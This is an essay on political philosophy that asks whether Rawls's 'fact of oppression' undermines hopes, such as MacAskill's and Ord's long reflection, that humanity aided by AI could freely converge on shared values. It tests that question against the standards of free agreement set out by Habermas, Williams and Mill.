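# The Fact of Oppression and Whether a Civilization-Wide Moral Convergence Could Be Free

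## What is the fact of oppression, and why would it matter to a civilization settling its values?

The fact of oppression is the claim, made by the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), that a whole society can go on sharing one religious, philosophical or moral doctrine only if its government uses oppressive force to maintain it. Rawls meant this as a general truth about political societies, and he applied it to secular moralities, including liberal ones, as well as to religions.

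The claim bears on a much newer proposal. Some philosophers who write about the very long-term future hope that humanity, once it is safe from catastrophe and has advanced artificial intelligence to help, will take the time to work out what is truly valuable and agree on the answer. If Rawls was right, that agreement will last only if the state uses force to maintain it.

### Rawls's problem after *A Theory of Justice*

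In his best-known book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defended a theory he called justice as fairness, which holds that the right principles for a society are the ones its members would agree to under fair conditions. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, such as freedom of conscience and the vote, and would accept inequalities of wealth only where everybody had a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off gained the most.

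Thirty years later, in *Justice as Fairness*, a restatement of the theory, Rawls (2001) admitted that he had never discussed in the first book whether the theory was part of a complete moral outlook or something narrower. Readers could fairly take it for part of a complete outlook. That was a problem because the citizens of a free country live under the same laws but do not share a complete moral outlook. Whatever each citizen believes, the law either establishes a national church or doesn't, and either gives women equal rights or doesn't.

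The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* separates two questions. The question of legitimacy is what entitles citizens to force a single law on people whose ideas of right and wrong differ from their own. The question of stability is why a citizen would willingly obey laws that come from people whose values she rejects, since no social order lasts long unless most people obey willingly. Rawls traced the problem back to the religious wars that followed the Reformation, which ended in a grudging acceptance of toleration. His solution depends on four terms.

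A *comprehensive doctrine* is a religious, philosophical or moral view about what is valuable in life as a whole, not only in politics. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) called a moral view "general" when it applies to a wide range of subjects, and "comprehensive" when it includes ideas of what has value in human life and ideals of character that guide much of a person's conduct. Utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, was one of his clear cases, because utilitarians apply the same principle to promises between friends, the tax code and the law of nations. Catholicism is also comprehensive. Rawls thought that perhaps most people hold a loose mixture of religious, personal and political values rather than a complete system, and he called this a partially comprehensive view.

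A *political conception of justice* is also a moral view, but Rawls confined it to a society's main political, social and economic institutions. It draws on ideas already familiar in the public life of a democracy, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal, and it presupposes no particular religion or philosophy. For example, a person can accept that the state must leave every citizen free to choose a religion without having any opinion on whether God exists or what the best life would be.

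The *fact of reasonable pluralism* is Rawls's claim that free institutions lastingly produce many conflicting but reasonable comprehensive doctrines. In his sense of the word, reasonable citizens offer one another terms of cooperation that all could accept, keep to those terms if others do, and decline to impose their own doctrine even when they have the votes. A devout Muslim and an atheist can both be reasonable in this sense even if each thinks the other is badly wrong about the universe. Rawls thought the difficulty of the questions and the differences in people's experience were enough to explain such disagreement, without assuming stupidity or selfishness. He called these obstacles the burdens of judgment.

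In an *overlapping consensus*, people with different comprehensive doctrines support the same political conception of justice, each for reasons within their own doctrine. The encyclopedia's example is the Second Vatican Council, which declared in 1965 that every person has a right to religious freedom. The bishops based that right on human dignity, which they believed people know through revelation and reason. An atheist can defend the same right by arguing that no government is competent to choose a religion for anyone. They agree about the law but reject each other's premises. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, or *modus vivendi*, which each side keeps only while it lacks the power to win. In an overlapping consensus, people keep supporting the arrangement even when their own group becomes the strongest.

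### The claim itself

Rawls built his later theory on five general facts about political life. The first is reasonable pluralism, and the second is the fact of oppression. "A continuing shared adherence to one comprehensive doctrine", he wrote, "can be maintained only by the oppressive use of state power". He added that this use of power brings official crimes and inevitable cruelty, followed by the corruption of religion, philosophy and science.

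His example was medieval Europe, where most people more or less shared the Catholic faith. The Inquisition, he wrote, "was not an accident" of that society. The shared faith lasted because the Inquisition suppressed heresy. In a footnote, he extended the example from the time of St. Augustine into the eighteenth century and acknowledged that dwelling on this history had influenced the content and tone of his theory.

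Rawls then argued that a society that shared a form of utilitarianism, or the moral views of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill, would also need oppressive sanctions to stay that way. Kant and Mill are surprising examples, because Kant made autonomy, the capacity of people to govern themselves by reason, central to his ethics, and Mill wrote *On Liberty*. But in his 1987 essay Rawls had already explained why he counted their liberalism as comprehensive. Kant based his case for free institutions on the ideal of autonomy and Mill based his on individuality, and many citizens of a democracy do not hold those ideals of how to live. Many people would rather follow their parents' customs than experiment with ways of living, and a government determined to keep everyone committed to Mill's views would have to use sanctions against them.

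Rawls gave less support for the secular half of the claim than for the religious half. He cited no historical case of a state enforcing Kant's philosophy, and he introduced the extension to secular doctrines with the words "we suppose".

Rawls's claim is about *continuing* adherence to a shared doctrine, so it leaves open how a society might first come to hold one. It is also about political societies rather than churches or clubs. A monastery can keep a single doctrine for centuries by letting doubters leave. Rawls treated political society as closed, which people enter by birth and leave by death, and he held that state power is always coercive. The assumption of closure would be less of a simplification for a civilization that included all of humanity than it is for a country, since a dissenter would have nowhere else to go.

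### The long reflection

The best-known version of the opposing hope is the long reflection, a proposal that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill started from the history of moral error. Aristotle cared a great deal about ethics and was far ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill argued that people today are probably making equally deep mistakes without noticing, and that humanity should try to find them before it does something irreversible, such as spreading to the stars and building one particular kind of civilization there.

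He imagined perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is of value, and in another interview he spoke of a million years. He said that ten thousand years, in a future of billions, is like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. Ord's guess in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, was shorter, at centuries or more.

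In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord described the long reflection as the second of three phases. In the first, humanity reaches what he called existential security by reducing the risk of extinction, or of any other permanent loss of its prospects, and keeping it low. He put that risk at about one in six for this century. During the long reflection, which lasts as long as it needs to, people work out what a great future would look like. In the last phase they build it. Ord compared this order to dealing with a burning house, where you put out the fire and fit alarms and sprinklers before deciding what to do with everything you own. MacAskill described much the same sequence but put more emphasis on keeping options open, so that nobody commits humanity to one moral view, or even to one method of moral inquiry, before the thinking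 is done.

The intended result of the reflection matters most for a comparison with Rawls. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that the reflection's ultimate aim was a "final answer" about "the best kind of future for humanity". *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the idea, includes the passage. Ord then ranked the possibilities. The answer might be the true one, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, it might be whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot settle some disputes, the aim becomes the best conciliation between the remaining views, perhaps by dividing up the galaxies among them.

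Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that he wanted a consensus that "stands the test of time", not just the point at which political rivals stop fighting. He meant one that we would expect people in a thousand years to accept. Such a consensus is very close to what Rawls said no society can have without oppression.

Neither philosopher proposed using force. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enormous amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view by themselves, if there is one. If they didn't, he said, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. *Better Futures*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse (2025), considered a society that "accurately converges onto the right moral view" and is motivated to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse set coercion aside in a note because they saw no reason to think that being right about morality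 helps a group to win a fight. Critics have asked whether the reflection would require coercion even if its proponents don't intend it.

### Why advanced AI makes this pressing

Because of AI, the moral reflection that MacAskill and Ord had pictured taking centuries or millennia could fall to people alive now. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026), MacAskill pointed out that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. He expects people to make decisions during that transition that could set the course of the future indefinitely. He added that superintelligence could supply so much thinking that the reflective process might not take very long in calendar time.

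AI also changes how a civilization could settle its values. In an interview in MichaelA's collection, MacAskill said it would be reckless to simply tell very capable AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He preferred systems that would do moral philosophy, give people arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for them, while people kept the final judgment. He allowed that this judgment might gradually pass to the machines over a very long time.

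If this worked as he hoped, AI might help people agree without anyone pushing them. But a government could use the same technology to hold a population to one doctrine. Ord worried about lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become practically impossible to change for a very long time. He named surveillance, sophisticated lie detection and genetic engineering as tools that might one day make an oppressive system permanent. Inquisitors had to rely on informers and confessions, so a modern state would be much better equipped for the kind of oppression Rawls described.

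### Would the shared values be a comprehensive doctrine?

Rawls's charge applies only to agreement on a comprehensive doctrine, so whether it applies here depends on what people would be agreeing about. The most ambitious version of the proposal fits Rawls's definition closely. MacAskill described the goal in 2018 as something like "the purpose of civilization", and he gave the meaning of life as one of the questions to settle. An answer to that question would include a view of what has value in human life, which is central to Rawls's definition. It would also apply to nearly every subject, which makes it much broader than Mill's ideal of individuality.

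A defender could fairly reply that a ranking of possible futures covers less than a religion does. People might agree that one future is better than another and still hold different ideals of personal virtue or pray to different gods. The shared view would then be only partially comprehensive, but Rawls's objection would still apply. He denied that free citizens can agree on any doctrine, "whether fully or partially comprehensive", as the basis for settling the fundamental questions of political justice. Those questions would surely include what humanity should do with the reachable universe and who gets a say in it.

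Other parts of the proposal require much less agreement. MacAskill suggested that people with very different values could all support the reflection itself, because more knowledge, more empathy and more time to think seem good from almost any moral standpoint. That resembles an overlapping consensus, in which each party supports the same process for its own reasons. Ord's fallback, dividing up the galaxies, would be a bargain among people who still disagree.

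MacAskill has since moved further in this direction. He now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a broader term for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. To describe what such a society needs, he adapted Rawls's concept of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. His candidates for the equivalent goods for whole societies include material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, he described viatopia as a place where many moral points of view can flourish, so nobody would have to give up a comprehensive doctrine to live there.

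But MacAskill himself describes a viatopia as a waystation. A society could pass through it and end in a compromise between lasting differences, and the fact of oppression would then be a weak objection to that outcome. The case is harder if humanity leaves the waystation with a single answer about what is valuable and intends to keep it.

Rawls's first two facts raise different problems for that case. If free institutions keep producing conflicting doctrines, it is doubtful that everyone would arrive at the same answer. And if only oppression can keep a shared doctrine in place, then even an agreement that began with honest argument would eventually need enforcers, because children would grow up who had taken no part in the argument, and some of them would think differently. So we need to ask whether a whole civilization could come to share its values freely, and whether it could go on sharing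 them while everyone remained free to change their mind.

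## What exactly does Rawls claim, and how strong is the argument for it?

Rawls made three claims about shared doctrines and oppression that are easy to confuse. The *origin claim* is that a society can come to share one comprehensive doctrine only through force. The *persistence claim* is that a society can continue to share a doctrine only through force, however its members came to believe it. The *tendency claim* is that a doctrine most people share tends to become oppressive, even if it spread without force.

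Suppose one book persuaded everybody on Earth to become a utilitarian next year. The origin claim would then be false. We would have to wait a few generations to test the persistence claim, and we would judge the tendency claim by how the utilitarians treated the first people who changed their minds.

### The 1987 list and the later wording

Rawls makes all three claims in one sentence of his 1987 essay on overlapping consensus and the footnote to that sentence. In the main text, he writes that agreement on one comprehensive conception "could be maintained only by" oppressive state power, which is the persistence claim. The footnote lists seven social and historical conditions of modern democracy. The third is that agreement on a single doctrine "presupposes the oppressive use of state power". This item omits the word "maintained", so read literally it covers how the agreement begins as well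 as how it lasts. The fifth is that a widely shared doctrine "tends to become oppressive and stifling".

In the third item, people agree because the state oppresses them, whereas in the fifth they already agree and the oppression follows. Rawls didn't explain how agreement would lead to oppression, but it is easy to imagine believers coming to run the schools, courts and newspapers, and eventually seeing no reason to tolerate doubters. The word "stifling" suggests that he was thinking of more than police and prisons. The fifth claim is also the most cautious of the three, because it describes a tendency, which a society might notice and resist.

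In his later list of five general facts in *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls left out the tendency claim but kept the persistence claim, which is about *continuing* adherence. The passage in *Political Liberalism* (1993) has nearly the same wording and is also about what a society needs to "remain" united. Morton (2018) quotes it in full in *Pragmatism, Pluralism, and the Burdens of Judgment*. Since Rawls repeated the persistence claim most carefully, it is the one to test first.

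Rawls never quite dropped the origin claim, though. Near the end of *Justice as Fairness*, he called a free democratic society united on one comprehensive doctrine utopian in the bad sense, and added that "achieving it" would require oppressive state power. He said this held for a liberal moral theory built out of his own ideas as much as for the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther. I would not put much weight on one sentence, especially since the book's editor, Erin Kelly, noted in her foreword that this part was among the least finished. The sentence also concerns a society that is already democratic and therefore, in Rawls's view, already divided. But humanity is divided today too, so any future convergence would also have to start from division.

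Rawls's inclusion of Kant and Mill invites the objection that both philosophers would forbid a government to punish people for rejecting their philosophy, so it is unclear how a society of Kantians could need oppression to stay Kantian. In a note to the passage in *Political Liberalism*, Rawls agreed that neither doctrine permits such sanctions, but replied that a society in which everyone held a doctrine like Mill's could not last long, if one ever came into existence.

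On this reply, the persistence claim becomes that a society sharing one comprehensive doctrine will either use force to keep it or lose it. The medieval Church used force, whereas a society of sincere Millians would have to let its agreement lapse, and within a few generations its members would hold many different views. So if Rawls was right, a civilization that converged on its values and went on respecting freedom would come to disagree again rather than turn into an Inquisition. That would undermine Ord's hope for a consensus that still holds after a thousand years, but it is much less frightening than a permanent police state.

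### The argument in steps

Rawls never laid out his reasoning as a formal argument. The following reconstruction stays close to his text:

1. People who think about religion, philosophy and morality under free institutions face the burdens of judgment, and nobody can remove those burdens.
2. Because of the burdens, such people will not all come to hold the same comprehensive doctrine, and they will go on disagreeing for as long as their institutions stay free.
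3. So if a whole society does go on sharing one doctrine, something other than free reasoning must be keeping its members together.
4. Only the oppressive use of state power could do that.
5. Therefore a whole society can go on sharing one doctrine only through the oppressive use of state power.

Step 2 is the fact of reasonable pluralism. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls calls diversity among reasonable doctrines "the inevitable long-run result" of human reason working under enduring free institutions. But the burdens of judgment show only that careful people *can* disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

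Morton, who defends Rawls, takes the burdens of judgment to mean that human reason cannot guarantee agreement. He says people may still agree on a particular question if they happen to take the same stance on the points that reason leaves open, but that the mere possibility of their taking different stances is enough to undermine the hope of widespread agreement on a comprehensive doctrine. I think he concludes this too quickly, because even if disagreement is possible, we don't know whether it will involve half the population or one person in a thousand.

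Morton was answering the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, who think that a pluralist like Rawls has to distinguish disputes that people cannot settle with their present resources from disputes that nobody could ever settle. Morton rejects the distinction because he thinks no moral question is impossible to settle, and that there are only questions on which people may or may not end up agreeing. This makes Rawls's view easier to defend as philosophy, since it then requires no theory about the nature of values. But it also weakens the case for calling disagreement "inevitable". If people could in principle agree on any question, then whether disagreement is permanent depends on facts about people and their circumstances, which can change.

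A better case for step 2 starts from how much a comprehensive doctrine covers. Suppose a doctrine settles ten hard questions, and 90% of careful people would accept its answer to each one. If their answers were independent, only about 35% would accept all ten. The true figure would be higher because the answers are connected. For example, someone who accepts the Catholic view of the sacraments is more likely to accept the Catholic view of marriage. Even so, the more a doctrine covers, the more chances people have to disagree with it. This is a good reason to expect some disagreement about whole doctrines in a free society, but it doesn't rule out a large majority accepting the same one.

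It would also be unfair to demand a guarantee that people will freely converge on a whole moral doctrine, since Rawls offered none for his own overlapping consensus. He wrote that there is "plainly no guarantee" that it will form, and he asked for good fortune and enough time. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Taking reasonable pluralism seriously*, describes the standard that Rawls set himself as rational hope, which requires more than showing that the outcome is logically possible but doesn't require a guarantee. Someone who hopes for free convergence on a moral doctrine should have to meet the same standard.

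### What else could hold a doctrine in place?

The largest gap is at step 4. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls asked why free institutions lead to diversity and why it would take state power to overcome it. His explanation, the burdens of judgment, answers only the first question. A page later he wrote that a democracy cannot use state power to eradicate diversity, and must therefore look for a narrower, political agreement. He did not consider whether anything other than state power might reduce the diversity.

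Many other things keep people in a shared belief. Parents bring up children in it. Custom makes it the obvious thing to believe, so most people never think of leaving. Isolation keeps them from meeting anyone who believes something else. Neighbours can shun a doubter, refuse to hire her or refuse to marry into her family, without any official's involvement. Mill thought that this kind of social pressure could be harder to escape than the law. Finally, each generation might hear the arguments for the doctrine and be persuaded because the arguments are good.

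Some of these are hardly free. A village that ruins anyone who leaves the church, for example, has not reached its agreement by honest reflection. But none of them is the oppressive use of *state* power, so step 4 is false unless Rawls can show that they always fail in the long run.

This is awkward for Rawls because he relied on upbringing himself. He claims that people who grow up under just institutions acquire a "reasoned and informed allegiance" to them that is strong enough to keep those institutions stable from one generation to the next. If growing up in a just society can keep most people loyal to a political conception of justice, why couldn't growing up among Kantians keep most people Kantian?

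Rawls would probably answer that a political conception asks for much less and draws on ideas citizens already have. This answer has some force, since a child can learn to respect other people's rights without learning a complete philosophy of life. But Rawls thought the obstacles to agreement were "particularly acute" for political judgments, so he could not say that people agree easily about politics. He needs some further reason why upbringing can produce agreement on a political conception but not on a wider doctrine.

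The argument can be strengthened. If free institutions always produce lasting disagreement, as step 2 claims, then a society without disagreement cannot have them. Informal pressures also tend to weaken where people have real freedoms. A woman who can read what she likes, earn her own living and move to another town has much less to fear from her neighbours. To keep everybody in the faith for centuries, a community might have to persuade the government to take those freedoms away.

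I find this version more convincing than the original, but it proves less. A society can lack free institutions because its government fails to protect people from their families, employers or churches, so whoever is limiting their freedom need not be the state. The stronger version also treats step 2 as a law without exceptions, and the burdens of judgment don't support that.

### How much agreement are we talking about?

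Rawls wrote of a society "united" on one doctrine, and much depends on whether that means everybody or just most people. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why.

Divide a population into adherents of some doctrine and dissenters, counting children with their parents until they make up their own minds. In each generation a share *d* of the adherents leave the doctrine, and a share *r* of the dissenters come back to it or join it for the first time. If *x* is the share of the population that adheres, then *dx* of the population leaves and *r*(1 − *x*) joins. The share stops changing when these two flows are equal, which happens at

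*x* = *r* / (*r* + *d*).

Suppose that 5% of adherents leave in each generation and 20% of dissenters return. The long-run share of adherents is then 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. A society that began with everyone in agreement would fall to 95% after one generation, about 91% after two and about 81% after ten. A doctrine that began with only 10% of the population would climb to about 76% after ten generations and also settle at 80%. With these rates, it makes no difference in the long run whether the society started out united.

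If nobody ever returned, the same 5% leaving each generation would make adherents a minority after fourteen generations, or a little over four centuries. This is close to what Rawls predicted for a society of Kantians. He may have been picturing people who leave a doctrine and never return, as one might if one thinks that disagreement only accumulates.

Near-unanimity is much harder to keep. For a 99% share, *r* has to be 99 times *d*. If 20% of dissenters return each generation, no more than about one adherent in 500 can leave. Even if every dissenter returned within a generation, only about 1% of adherents could leave. Among the ten billion people MacAskill imagined taking part in a long reflection, a 99% consensus would still leave a hundred million dissenters.

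Real rates would not stay constant. A lone dissenter in a village may give up and conform, while dissenters who can find one another may never go back. More importantly, we can't tell from the share of adherents whether they are free. An inquisition lowers *d* by punishing people who leave and raises *r* by making heretics recant, but a very good argument could have the same effect on both numbers.

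Rawls's language varies on which kind of unity he had in mind. In his first book he imagined a society in which "all the members" affirm the same doctrine, and in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (Rawls 2005) he called that society impossible. But he described medieval Europe as only "more or less" united. Morton quotes Burton Dreben, a colleague and close friend of Rawls, who understood him to deny that reason alone could bring even "sufficient numbers" of reasonable people to the same philosophical doctrine.

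If Rawls meant that only oppression could keep everybody in one doctrine, he was very probably right, since some people will always leave any doctrine they are free to leave. But then his claim is no objection to a civilization in which 80% or 90% of people share a moral doctrine and the rest live among them unharmed. If he meant that only oppression could keep a large majority in one doctrine, his claim would rule that civilization out as a free one, but the burdens of judgment don't show that free people could never sustain such a majority. For a lasting democracy, Rawls himself required only the willing support of "at least a substantial majority" of its politically active citizens.

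### A forecast, or an assumption?

So far I have treated the fact of oppression as a claim about how societies behave, which is how Rawls introduced it. In the 1987 footnote, he said we know the first six of his seven conditions from our shared history and the evident features of our political culture and present circumstances. He called them part of the "common sense political sociology" of democratic societies. One of the six is that economic and technological conditions favour democracy, so he knew that some of the background could change. If the fact of oppression is a sociological claim, historical cases can count against it, and we can ask whether it would still hold for people whose circumstances are nothing like ours.

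In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong defends a different reading of Rawls's later theory. On what he calls the "external" conception of political liberalism, pluralism is a fact about actual liberal societies that a theory of justice has to accommodate. On the "internal" conception, which he prefers, the theory is about idealized citizens who by definition accept the burdens of judgment and agree that society should be a fair system of cooperation among free and equal people. Their disagreement about how to live is therefore built into the theory. Quong asks whether these citizens could justify their laws to one another. If they could, liberalism is at least coherent.

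Some of what Rawls wrote fits this reading. He faulted his first book for ignoring a pluralism "to which its own principles lead", which suggests that liberalism itself produces pluralism rather than merely encountering it. But if we adopt the internal conception, we can no longer use pluralism to predict what people will believe. A survey showing that the whole world had become Kantian would not refute Quong. Anyone who wants to warn a future civilization that it will have to enforce its consensus has to use the sociological version and accept the risk that the evidence will contradict it.

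Freyenhagen gives another version of the fact of oppression, based on justification. He writes that where reasonable citizens are divided, nobody could justify a comprehensive doctrine to all of them, so the state could impose it only by coercion. History cannot refute this version, because it includes no prediction about how many people will dissent. It does not apply to a society in which everyone really agrees, but it applies again as soon as one reasonable person changes her mind. In the society where 80% share a doctrine, the complaint arises if the majority writes its doctrine into laws that the other 20% must obey, even if nobody persecutes them.

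All these readings assume that the people who disagree are reasonable. Aaron Ancell doubts that we can assume this even in an ideal liberal society. In *The Fact of Unreasonable Pluralism* (2019), he pointed out that political liberals arrive at the problem of reasonable pluralism by insisting on being realistic about what free institutions produce. He argued that if they were equally realistic about everything else, they would have to accept that widespread support for *unreasonable* moral and political views is also inevitable in any liberal society.

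If Ancell is right, some people would reject moral convergence out of spite, vanity or the wish to dominate others, even if advanced AI could settle every dispute among careful and fair-minded people. But the same people would reject Rawls's political conception too. Rawls accepted that every actual society will normally contain numerous unreasonable doctrines, and he did not conclude that a just democracy must be oppressive. He required only that such doctrines not become popular enough to undermine the basic justice of the society he had in mind.

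A defender of moral convergence can fairly ask for the same allowance. Most people might share a doctrine while the dissenters, reasonable or not, kept their votes, their jobs and their right to argue. Rawls could still object if the majority used the law to make everyone live by the doctrine, but not merely because some people would never accept it, since some would never accept his own theory either.

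## When is an agreement free?

Families, employers and neighbours can hold people to a doctrine without help from the state, so the absence of an inquisition doesn't prove that an agreement is free. Philosophers have proposed several better tests. Rawls gave his in a footnote to the 1987 essay, where he assumed that a free and willing agreement is one that people's "considered convictions on due reflection" endorse, a condition he called reflective equilibrium.

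A person reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together after she has thought hard about both. Suppose a woman believes doctors should always do whatever saves the most lives, but is also certain that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to get organs for five sick ones. She can give up the principle, change her mind about the surgeon, or look for a better principle that explains why this case is different. She keeps revising her views until they no longer conflict.

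### Three countries that agree

Three imaginary countries can show what this test catches and what it misses. In each, 95% of adults say they believe that nothing ultimately matters except reducing suffering. None imprisons anyone for rejecting this doctrine, and all let people emigrate to neighbouring countries where most people believe something else.

- In the *debating country*, people came to agree over two centuries of open argument. Dissenters still publish, teach and run for office, and the courts protect their right to do so.
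- In the *shunning country*, the law protects free speech too, but anyone who doubts the doctrine in public loses their job and most of their friends.
- In the *schoolbook country*, a ruler rewrote the schoolbooks three generations ago to teach the doctrine as settled fact, and left out everything its critics had said. Adults may say what they like, but few have ever wanted to disagree. The ruler's successors still choose the books, and nobody can overrule them.

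Most people in the debating country pass Rawls's test, since they have heard the objections and still believe the doctrine. In the shunning country, sincere believers may pass, but people who only pretend to believe fail because they don't have the conviction.

But almost everyone in the schoolbook country could pass this test too. They took their judgments about cases from the same books as their principles, so the two fit together with little effort. A mind designed to agree would pass just as easily.

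Rawls had a partial answer to this. In *Justice as Fairness*, he distinguished a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person changes her views only as much as needed to make them fit together, from a wide one, in which she has also considered the main alternatives and the arguments for them. People in the schoolbook country have never seen the alternatives, so they fall short of the wide version. But if a visitor gave a forty-year-old there the missing books, she would judge their arguments using convictions she had picked up at school. She might change her mind. If she didn't, it would be hard to tell how much of her agreement was still the ruler's doing.

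It is also unclear whether the reflection has to take place. If it is enough that people endorse the doctrine now, the test is very easy to pass. If the test is whether they *would* endorse it after ideal reflection, some philosopher has to work out what they would endorse, and it no longer matters whether anybody has agreed. Enzo Rossi (2014), in *Legitimacy and Consensus in Rawls' Political Liberalism*, found a similar problem in Rawls's account of when a government is legitimate. He argued that Rawls's idea of consensus shifts between a redundant idealized agreement and a free-for-all.

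### Only the better argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in 2026, based his test on how people argue with one another rather than on what each of them concludes alone. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), he described a discussion in which "the unforced force of the better argument" alone determines whether people say yes or no. He listed four features that anyone who argues in earnest has to assume the discussion has:

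1. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is absent because others shut them out.
2. Everyone has an equal chance to contribute.
3. People mean what they say.
4. No coercion, external or internal, affects their answers.

His principle for judging moral rules follows from this picture. A rule is valid only if everyone it affects *could* accept it in such a discussion because the reasons convinced them. Two firms that sign a contract because each expects to profit have not agreed in this sense.

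The shunning country clearly fails, because people there are afraid to disagree and many who agree don't mean it. The schoolbook country fails because its ruler shut the critics out before the discussion started. Its doctrine might still be valid by Habermas's standard, since people might have accepted it after a fair debate, but they never had one. The debating country comes closest to passing, though no real debate gives everybody an equal hearing, and Habermas knew his standard was an idealization.

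Habermas wrote that the absence of coercion applies to the process of argument itself, not to how people treat each other outside it. So if a country reached agreement through a perfectly fair debate and then started firing anyone who tried to reopen the question, the original agreement would still pass the test.

He also thought that in a modern society with many ways of life, trying to work out one shared idea of the good was "doomed to failure". He hoped instead for agreement on rules that treat everyone's interests fairly. He was about as pessimistic as Rawls about agreement on whole doctrines, so anyone who uses his test to describe a free moral convergence is applying it to more than he did.

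### Did power produce the belief?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that a state has to offer a justification of its power to each person it claims authority over, and that power alone justifies nothing. But a state can drill people into accepting its justification. He therefore endorsed what he called the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

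Ugur Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains the fault as a kind of circular reasoning. Suppose priests taught peasants that priests are entitled to rule, and the peasants believe it for that reason. If asked how they know the priests are reliable on this subject, the peasants can only point to what the priests taught them, so they have no independent reason to trust the priests.

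This doesn't discredit everything that people learn under compulsion. States also force children to go to school and learn geometry. Williams replied that teachers have no obvious motive to teach false geometry, and that their pupils learn to check proofs themselves. A lesson about who deserves to rule is different if the teachers belong to the ruling class and the pupils have no independent way to check it.

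By this standard the schoolbook country fails if its books teach that the ruler is entitled to power because he reduces suffering. If the doctrine gave the ruler no support, or even implied that he should resign, Williams's principle as he worded it would no longer apply, although the children would have had just as little choice about what to believe. In the shunning country the power belongs to employers and neighbours, so we have to extend the principle beyond the state. If people accept that doubters deserve to lose their jobs only because they themselves grew up afraid of losing theirs, their acceptance shouldn't count. The debating country passes, at least for its first few generations.

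Williams thought the principle was sound but hard to apply, because we have to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power, and most beliefs have several causes. For example, a sincere utilitarian in the schoolbook country may have learned the doctrine at school, watched her father die in pain and then read some philosophy. Williams also doubted that Habermas could say in advance which kinds of power would spoil a conversation, since persuasion is a kind of power and good teachers charm their pupils as well as giving them reasons. The same doubt applies to AI persuasion.

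Aytac objects instead that people can fail Williams's test even when nobody is dominating them. For example, a government that persecutes a minority may win the loyalty of the majority, who come to see the rulers as their own kind. Coercive power produced that loyalty, but the rulers did not use it on the people who are loyal. Aytac concludes that the test detects a defect in how people form their beliefs, which isn't always a sign that someone is oppressing them. He counts this against Williams's theory of the state, but it is useful for judging moral convergence because it means we have to ask separately where people's beliefs came from and how their society treats them now.

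### Mill on neighbours and on settled truths

John Stuart Mill warned about social pressure and hoped that agreement would grow. Both views bear on free agreement.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill described social pressure as a tyranny that needs no laws. Its penalties are usually less extreme than a court's, but they reach much further into daily life. In the second chapter, he added that keeping people from earning a living is as bad as imprisoning them, though people with a secure income risked only being disliked.

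Social pressure also makes it hard to know how many people really agree. Mill thought that this kind of intolerance doesn't root out opinions but only leads people to disguise them. In his day, English courts refused to hear witnesses who said they didn't believe in God. Mill pointed out that an atheist who was willing to lie could still testify, so the rule excluded only the honest ones. For the same reason, we shouldn't trust the figure of 95% in the shunning country. The true share of believers might be 60%, with another 35% pretending to agree, and each of those pretending may think they are nearly alone.

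Mill's warning is hard to turn into a precise test. People are entitled to choose their friends, and any society that takes a moral view seriously will think less of those who reject it. Most people today would rather not have dinner with an open racist, and few of them would call that tyranny. Mill admitted that nearly everything remained to be done on where to draw the line. Depriving people of their livelihood clearly crosses it, so the shunning country fails the test. The debating country passes, though disagreement there probably causes some social awkwardness too.

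Mill's other claim is much more encouraging for anyone who hopes for moral convergence. He wrote that as humanity improves, the number of undisputed doctrines will keep growing, and that human well-being "may almost be measured" by the number and importance of the truths no longer contested. He called this narrowing of disagreement both inevitable and indispensable, but warned that it was dangerous when the shared opinion was false.

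Mill expected free discussion to bring more and more agreement, while Rawls expected free institutions to produce lasting disagreement. Both could be right, because people might settle one moral question after another, such as whether slavery is wrong or whether women should vote, and still disagree about God, the good life and what makes slavery wrong. Mill was describing a growing list of settled truths, which falls short of what Rawls called a comprehensive doctrine.

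Mill thought agreement has a drawback even when the shared belief is true. While a new creed is still contested, its followers know the arguments for it and feel their force. Once it is widely accepted, people inherit it instead of adopting it, and they forget first the reasons for it and then much of its meaning. His example was the Christianity of his own country, where believers sincerely revered the sayings that the poor are blessed and that one should not judge others, but hardly one in a thousand used them to guide his conduct. Mill also thought that a belief held without conviction would tend to give way to the flimsiest argument if people ever began to discuss it. That is a practical problem for a consensus that Ord wants to last a thousand years.

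Mill exempted mathematics from the need to hear opposing views, because all the argument there is on one side. In morals and politics, he thought three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion lies in showing why rival opinions only seem right, so a person who has never met those rivals hardly knows her own view. When real opponents die out, he wanted teachers to find a substitute. He admired Socrates' method of questioning people until they saw that they didn't understand their own opinions. If there were no opponents, he said, we should imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilled devil's advocate could invent.

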